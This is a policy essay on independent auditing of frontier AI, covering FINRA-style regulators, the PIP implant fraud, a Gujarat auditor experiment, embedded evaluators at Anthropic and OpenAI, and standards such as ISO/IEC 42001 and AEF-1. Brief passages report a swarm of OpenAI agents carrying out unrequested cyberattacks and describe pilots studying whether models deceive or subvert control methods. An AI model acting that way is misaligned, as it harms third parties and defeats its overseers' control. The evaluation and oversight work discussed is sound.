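American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money so that the body could afford scarce experts and large amounts of computing. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

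Such a body could pay private-sector salaries and have legal power to enforce its rules, but that power has to come from the state. Among federal agencies, only the SEC has a clear legal basis for delegating powers to a self-regulatory body (Fortune, 2026). The Trump administration considered a body that would report to the SEC, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

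Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The plan therefore lacks the most useful feature of the FINRA model, which is that a broker loses its livelihood if it is expelled. A developer that left a purely voluntary authority could keep selling its models.

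Public supervision would still leave some dangers. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, yet Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report worries about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. They also point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, a problem that FINRA has never had.

| Body | Who appoints it | Source of authority | What it may demand to see | Response to a bad result | Hiring and adapting | Characteristic failure |
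|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | The developer | Contract | What the contract lists | Adverse report, refusal to sign, resignation | Fast, at market salaries | Leniency towards a client |
| Non-profit evaluator | Itself, though it needs an invitation for deep access | Reputation and an access agreement | Nothing non-public without consent | Publication | Adapts fast, grows with its funding | Self-censorship to keep access |
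| Government AI institute | Ministers | Public mandate, often with voluntary agreements | Little, unless a law adds powers | Warnings to the developer and to departments that can restrict a model | Slow, and dependent on political interest | Political swings |
| EU notified body | A member state designates it; the manufacturer picks it | Product law | Design files, premises and products | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of a certificate | Private hiring, but slow designation | Doing only what the rules require |
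| California IVO | A state agency designates it; the developer may hire it | Designation plus contract | What the contract lists | Adverse report | Private hiring; criteria due by 2028 | A badge that readers mistake for an endorsement |
| Supervised industry regulator | Industry and public members, under a public agency | Powers that the agency delegates | What its rules require of members | Fines or exclusion from the market, if the law allows | Potentially fast, with industry money | Serving its members |

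### How a licensed certifier missed a fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed a notified body to approve its designs and quality system, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. For years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved files. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced the company's founder to prison.

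TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, never examined PIP's business records and never ordered a test of the implants. These facts come from the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued the certifier, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

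An AI auditor could fail in similar ways. PIP had time to prepare its factory before each visit, and a developer that knows the dates of an audit can similarly serve the auditor a stricter filter for those weeks. TÜV Rheinland approved a system on paper while the factory made something else. An auditor who reads the procedure for blocking dangerous requests but never queries the versions that customers use could be deceived in the same way. Compute accounts and training records are the counterpart of the invoices, and a dishonest developer would have to falsify them as well.

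If auditors must investigate only when they have evidence of trouble, as the court ruled, they can avoid that duty by never looking. The rules should therefore require auditors to inspect, not just give them the power to do so. The EU drew this lesson for medical devices, and its 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years. A chatbot that changes every month would need audits far more often.

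Failures are harder to detect in AI safeguards than in implants. A laboratory could have identified the wrong silicone by testing a single implant, but no single test can show that an AI safeguard works. Surgeons could also report ruptured implants one by one, whereas an attack might be the first clear sign that a safeguard against biological weapons had failed.

### Which tasks belong to which body

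Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Private auditors also depend less on political will. The plan for a federally supervised regulator was under White House review and had stalled about two months later, while METR could keep publishing throughout.

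Governments have several advantages over private firms as auditors. A legislature can give a public body the right to enter premises, compel the disclosure of documents and block a release. Government scientists may also hold classified knowledge. A private biologist might see that a chatbot explains one step in making a pathogen, while a colleague with a security clearance would know whether real weapons programmes got stuck at that step. A public body also has no clients who might leave over an unfavourable audit. This advantage shrinks if developers grant it access voluntarily, because they can then withdraw that access.

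Stein and colleagues compared nine American audit regimes, including those for aircraft, radio devices, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, to find a way to divide the work. They split each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

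Public bodies tended to do more where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checks were costly and the evidence was sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Public involvement also rose with market concentration, plausibly because a public body can audit a few large companies itself but not thousands of gadget makers. Frontier AI has few developers and potentially severe, poorly understood risks. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks that require access to a model's internals or other sensitive information. They would leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests mostly to private auditors under public oversight.

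The comparison describes how American regulators divide the work, but the paper acknowledges that it did not measure whether the audits were effective. Some of its measures are crude, such as using specialists' salaries to represent how rare their skills are. Aviation is also an awkward example. It ranks among the regimes with the most public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. According to SiliconANGLE, Dario Amodei has suggested that the government could supervise AI much as the FAA supervises aviation. An AI regulator of this kind would need enough engineers of its own to avoid handing the work back to the developers.

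Private firms also look like a doubtful choice for auditing the security of the best-defended secrets. Stein and colleagues class security audits as sensitive but favour private firms because other industries already have well-developed methods. A private firm can check whether the servers that hold a model's weights meet an ordinary commercial standard, but judging whether they would withstand a foreign intelligence service would require information that governments rarely share.

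A joint audit is the sensible arrangement for the biological weapons safeguard. Government scientists would write the most dangerous questions and judge how much the answers would help an attacker. A private auditor would test the filter in every version that customers can use, read the list of exemptions and interview the staff who handle alerts. One of the two must sign the overall conclusion. Otherwise the scientists may find that the unfiltered model is dangerous and the private auditor may find that a customer is exempt from the filter, without anyone concluding that the customer has access to a dangerous model.

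### Too few qualified people

All these bodies would recruit from the same small pool. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since having a million files helps them no more than having none. Someone on the audit team has to know whom to question and be able to recognise a poor answer.

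Auditing the chatbot's safeguard would require at least a biologist, an engineer who has trained large models, a specialist in filters, a security expert, someone who has run a team that monitors abuse, and an auditor who understands how companies make decisions. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) likewise concludes that one person is unlikely to have all the skills for an AI audit. It suggests that the main auditor rely on the work of an outside expert, as in accountancy.

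Existing practice seems to fall short of Chiodo's standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of AI systems that combine several components. Nearly two-thirds of the documents describe audits in which several roles share the oversight, and the average is three auditor roles per document. A frontier developer employs many more kinds of specialist. Chiodo's rule is probably too strict for simple checks, since an auditor can confirm that a filter was switched on without being able to build one. The rule is much more convincing when the auditor must judge whether an engineer made a sound decision.

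Some audits would need long-term specialists. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking how well an organisation understands its own research as AI automates more of it. The auditors would need to be as technically qualified as subject experts and trained in the developer's methods and code. Outside auditors would have to stay for an extended period, and new people should periodically replace them, so each developer would need a second qualified team in reserve.

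Stein and colleagues' rough first estimate is that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. A simple calculation gives a lower figure for the audits alone. If one AAL-2 audit occupied eight people for six months, it would take four person-years, so auditing ten developers once a year would need 40 full-time auditors. Rotation could double that, and enforcement, supervision and research on better tests would add more.

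Even several hundred people would be a tiny profession compared with accountancy. Many of them could earn a great deal by building the models instead, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that the relevant expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Auditors can combine their expertise by forming consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Stein and colleagues propose a shared pool of firms, from which the authorities appoint auditors according to their expertise. They also suggest joint teams of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff could explain how its systems work, but they should not help to judge them. A country with only a dozen suitable specialists would probably do better to employ them in one public institute and lend them to private audits than to license six certifiers with two specialists each.

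## Keeping the auditor independent of the developer

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. This pressure may be unusually strong in AI, since an organisation that can audit a chatbot's safeguards may have only a few possible clients.

Research on credit ratings suggests that such fees do affect judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Some psychologists argue that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so auditors may be lenient without noticing it.

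### When honesty pays

The safeguards have to make false reports unprofitable for the auditor. In a simple model, an auditor who finds that a developer's filter fails can keep future business worth R by reporting that it works. With probability q, somebody discovers the falsehood and the auditor loses L through fines, lawsuits and departing clients. The expected loss from lying is qL, so honesty is more profitable only if qL is greater than R.

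If R is $2 million and L is $10 million, to use invented numbers, honesty pays only when q is above 20%. At 10%, the expected loss from lying is $1 million, less than the $2 million of business it saves. At 30%, the expected loss is $3 million, which is more than that business is worth.

In AI, the chance of discovering that an audit report was false could easily be low. By the time an attack exposes a weak safeguard, the developer may have changed it so often that nobody can tell whether the old report was false. The auditor's potential loss from being caught is also limited, because an auditor that owns only $1 million cannot lose $10 million.

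The problem gets much worse if the same auditor also hopes for $8 million of consulting work from the developer. R then rises to $10 million and q would have to exceed 100%, so no amount of checking could make honesty more profitable. The model leaves out conscience, which restrains many auditors, but an auditing system shouldn't have to depend on it.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | How it works |
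|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the auditor | Lowers R | Future work no longer depends on pleasing the developer |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee | Lowers R | The developer cannot withhold or raise the payment |
| A ban on consulting for the same developer | Lowers R | The auditor has no larger contract to protect |
| Cooling-off periods before changing jobs | Lowers R | A favourable report cannot earn its writer an immediate job |
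| Guaranteed access for a fixed term | Lowers R | The developer cannot end access after a bad finding |
| Unannounced re-checks by a second team | Raises q | Someone else may repeat the test |
| A right to publish evidence and its limits | Raises q | Outsiders have more to check |
| Pay linked to accuracy | Raises L | An auditor caught in an error earns less |
| Fines and loss of accreditation | Raises L | A false report can end the auditor's business |

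### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested several of these safeguards together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

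The factories still chose and paid their auditors, and the market had largely stopped producing real audits. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers, working with the regulator, randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the audit visit.

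In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The same colleges also made surprise visits to re-check some of the factories still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the re-checks fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

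Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some misreporting remained. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

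Duflo and colleagues tested the measures as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the measures depend on one another. A generous fee without re-checks leaves room for bribes, and re-checks do little if factories can still reward auditors who are known to be lenient. Random assignment won't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy led to further improvement in the second year.

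### Whether the result carries over to AI

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in 2010, and Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two sets. Firms that filed false reports under the old rules reported more truthfully under the new ones in the same season. This is especially encouraging for AI, because the field could change its auditors' contracts if they turned out to be too lenient, whereas it has too few auditors to replace them.

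Random assignment can work even in a small market. If three auditors are qualified to examine a developer, each will probably audit that developer again before long, but its chance of being picked doesn't depend on what it wrote last time. Random assignment fails when only one qualified auditor is left. This could happen because no other auditor has a biologist with the right expertise, or because the developer has disqualified the strictest auditor by hiring it as a consultant. Whoever runs the list should limit consulting by every auditor on it, including those not currently assigned.

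Re-checks are harder to carry over to AI audits. Two teams with the same instruments can measure emissions from the same chimney. A second AI team can also resend a thousand dangerous requests, provided the developer has kept a copy of the version the first team tested. But it cannot re-measure whether the company's managers take safety seriously, and two honest auditors might well disagree about that. If their pay depended on agreeing, both would learn to write what they expected the other to write. Auditors should be paid for accuracy only on tests that somebody can repeat.

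Re-checks are also less likely to catch a dishonest auditor when there are few audits. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. An AI auditor who conceals one serious failure in one audit has only a 20% chance of a re-check, and at exactly that chance, in the illustration above, an auditor does equally well by lying or being honest. With only ten or so developers, though, a second team could re-check part of every audit if enough qualified people were available.

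The fall in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI than the fall in false reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the factories at least once, so owners had good reason to care what the auditors wrote. A developer facing no comparable penalty might receive an honest report on its safeguard and do nothing. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can corrupt the audit, but it does not measure how large the effect would be in AI.

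### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company, although each of the obvious alternatives has a drawback. They also want standardised terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for the auditor with the most lenient ones.

The smallest change is for the developer to pay the auditor's whole fee before the work begins. New York's attorney general reached an agreement of this kind with credit rating agencies in 2008. Advance payment stops the developer from withholding money after an unwelcome result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next time.

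Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a body outside their control could assign the auditors. This comes closest to the Gujarat design. Deciding who runs the fund is difficult, because developers on its board could jointly favour lenient auditors, and voluntary contributors could threaten to stop paying. The Gujarat design is no guide to this problem, since the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

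If taxpayers fund auditors, the auditors lose their commercial reason to please developers but gain a political one, because a minister might cut the budget of an auditor that embarrassed a national champion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence, which suggests setting public budgets for several years at a time.

Donors can pay for audits without expecting anything from the developer, but donations may not keep pace with the amount of auditing needed, and some donors have their own stakes in AI companies. Hospitals, investors and insurers have a direct interest in accurate findings, but each can use a public audit without contributing to it, so most will wait for others to pay. They could limit the results to those who contribute, but then the public wouldn't see them.

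A common fund with outside assignment looks like the best of these options, because developers still bear the cost but don't choose who examines them. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. When it hired the consultancy Accenture in September to evaluate its models, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also proposed requiring large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and creating a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers can't shop for one they prefer. Because a fee is a financial tie, these rules would have to specify who pays the evaluator.

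### Ties that do not involve a fee

An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies may still depend on them in other ways. METR relies mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. It has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose in its reports any that it cannot remove.

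The blogger SE Gyges thinks these precautions fall far short. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges points out that the tokens could be worth millions of dollars. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wants METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

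Gyges also links METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit AI work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Coefficient Giving once supported the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that programme more recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant this money for METR but admits having no proof.

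The documented ties justify an outside review, even though they do not show that METR softens its findings. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May suggests that it can act as a check in some cases. But it might behave differently if a finding threatened a release worth billions, and nobody can tell from a milder case how it would act.

Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is a major customer as well as a paid evaluator. That makes it a second party in ISO/IEC terms. Its work may still be technically excellent, and a firm of its size could probably survive losing one client, but the work should not count as a third-party audit unless Accenture can show that its evaluators are insulated from the people who buy and sell Claude.

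People also move between auditors and developers. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason to be lenient, and one who left it last year may be judging a friend's work or her own. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. The profession is so small that a long general ban could seriously reduce the number of available auditors. If 20 of 60 qualified people had recently left a developer, banning them from all audits would remove a third of the workforce. A narrower rule could bar them from auditing their former employer but let them audit its competitors.

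Fear of losing access can influence an evaluator just as a fee can. In the model, R then stands for the value of that access, so refusing fees does not reduce R to zero. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for two years and requiring the developer to publicly explain why if it ends the arrangement early.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to it immediately.

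Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. Chiodo similarly worried about auditors befriending the staff. Both also distrusted Anthropic's plan to keep a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

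Gyges objects to the comparison with banking because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could ask METR's staff to leave. This seems right, and the difference also matters for capture. A supervisor who becomes friendly with a bank's employees still answers to a public employer, and the bank can't dismiss her.

One reply to Edwards and Chiodo is that an auditor that keeps its distance from the developer misses too much. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise months earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. Other risks depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

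Its main example is the summer's incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Apollo Research states that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The example is still persuasive, because no test of a finished product can reveal what happened during its development.

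Embedding evaluators in a company gives them knowledge but makes them somewhat less detached. An audit body can recover part of that detachment by dividing the work. Evaluators inside the company could gather evidence on the biological weapons safeguard and record what they saw. Colleagues who had never worked there could then read the record, question the evaluators and sign the conclusion. Replacing the inside team every year or so would also limit friendships with company staff, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

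### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic listed independence as a requirement, meaning that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

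Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace to the six METR employees it hosted, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. This arrangement makes the ban on operational dependence hard to apply strictly. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions but could require some redactions.

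Accenture's arrangement is much larger. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

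METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of the publication terms. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

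These terms protect METR's conclusion better than the reasoning behind it. Readers know that METR wrote its own conclusion and that important support for it is missing, but they cannot judge whether the missing evidence was sensitive enough to justify removing it. The outcome was better in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A neutral referee who could read the full text would help with disputed redactions, and neither side should pick the referee alone.

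OpenAI has gone less far. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would begin with pilots by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication.

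Each pilot has a limited task. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors. Apollo describes its access as subject to "scoped rules" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but it secured the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly.

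Apollo Research soon used that right. EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* that, by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Without the agreement on disclosure, readers might later have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

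The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the pilots because the partners were credible and OpenAI had accepted them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilots did not meet the pledge Altman had made on 12 September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles of AI legislation. A legal requirement would make it much harder for a developer to remove its evaluators after a negative report, but it would also have to settle who chooses them, or developers could comply by picking evaluators friendly to them.

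## Writing common standards and supervising the auditors

An auditor who is independent of the developer can still do poor work if nobody has settled what counts as a pass or how to test for it. Standards should settle both, but people use the word for three kinds of rules: what a developer must do, how to carry out an audit, and who is fit to be an auditor.

### What goes wrong when only one exists

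Suppose a country requires a chatbot's safeguard to block 99% of requests for help in making a biological weapon, but sets no standard for how auditors test this. One auditor sends 200 requests and passes the chatbot if it answers no more than two. A safeguard that blocks only 98% would still pass this test about 24% of the time by luck. Another auditor sends 2,000 requests and allows 20 failures, and the same safeguard would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. Both auditors have applied the rule correctly. They might also choose different kinds of requests, such as single questions in English or long conversations that build up to the dangerous part, and then even large samples would give different results. Developers would soon learn which auditor's test was easier to pass, and could hire that auditor.

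If the rules covered only audits, both auditors would send the same number of equally difficult requests and report about 98%, but nobody could say whether that was good enough. The developer would compare the result with its own policy, which it can rewrite. If the rules covered only auditors, qualified and impartial people could still disagree about the test and the pass mark.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a gap of this kind in the White House accord on hiring outside auditors. The accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about auditors, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

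### Rules for developers

The best-known standard for companies that build or use AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so it covers how an organisation runs itself. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

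A certifier visiting the chatbot's developer would ask whether it had a procedure for testing the biological weapons filter, who had approved the latest results and whether anyone had followed up on failures. The standard does not require a particular block rate, and the certifier does not have to send the chatbot any requests. A company with a mediocre filter could hold a valid certificate if it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures.

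The European Union is writing its own standards to support its AI Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft them in a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

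Only one standard, EN 18286, has got this far. It sets out a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October. The standard mainly supports one article of the EU AI Act, the one on quality management, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is exaggerated.

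The other standards are late. In May 2026 the committee sent a draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), to national members for comment. A draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage that month, 15 months after its due date. Its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, was more than eight months late and should appear in January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published standards from the committee and 35 still in development. These documents concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the EU relies for now on its code of practice.

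AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, writes the standard, which covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. Desai reports that the company and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a common type of examination of a service company's controls. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agent.

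ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 cover a company's procedures, while AIUC-1 also requires tests of what the product does. A customer who wants to know whether an agent will leak a stranger's address should ask for test results, because a management-system certificate doesn't show this. But AIUC-1 certification applies to a particular agent, so it provides little information about a developer's unreleased models or the security of its model weights.

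None of this gives an auditor of frontier AI much to check developers against on the most severe risks. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive requirements and mostly oblige companies to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor looking for a limit on how much an AI system may help with a biological weapon would usually have to look in the developer's own safety framework.

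### Rules for carrying out an audit

ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard that distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance, also governs how practitioners do the work. Before accepting a job, they must check that the criteria are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A request for an opinion on whether a developer "takes safety seriously" would fail this check, because two practitioners could read the phrase quite differently. Once they accept a job, practitioners must plan the work, gather enough evidence, document it and report a conclusion. The same requirements apply to assurance of a company's carbon emissions, so they cover the audit process but not technical methods such as how to attack an AI system's filter.

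ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to use suitable methods and show that they apply them competently. Doing so is harder in AI than in chemistry. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) stress in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that applying a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion. A laboratory could flawlessly run a multiple-choice biology test on a chatbot and still learn little about whether it would help someone grow a pathogen.

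Kalkar and colleagues want research institutes to study which AI tests measure what people say they measure, as forensic science has done in its "scientific foundation reviews". They also want auditors to admit when no reliable method exists for answering a question. The second rule would cost very little and could start immediately.

In November 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) found no standards to promote the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI. Several groups have since published partial guidance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. In July 2026, government institutes from ten jurisdictions issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation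 and Science, 2026). Such documents can make individual tests better and easier to compare, but they do not cover a whole audit, which also includes interviews, compute records and judgements about management.

### AEF-1 and its loopholes

AEF-1 is the most direct attempt to set rules for outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released it in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions covering access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency and the protection of sensitive information.

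SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, describes how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and states publicly if its access was too limited. It sometimes lets a company cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

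Adoption by organisations other than SecureBio is harder to establish. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the programme for the forum's launch, lists speakers from Transluce, SecureBio, METR, AVERI and the RAND Corporation, but speaking at a launch does not commit an organisation to the rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest that watchdogs check whether published assessments meet AEF-1, which would be more informative than a list of supporters.

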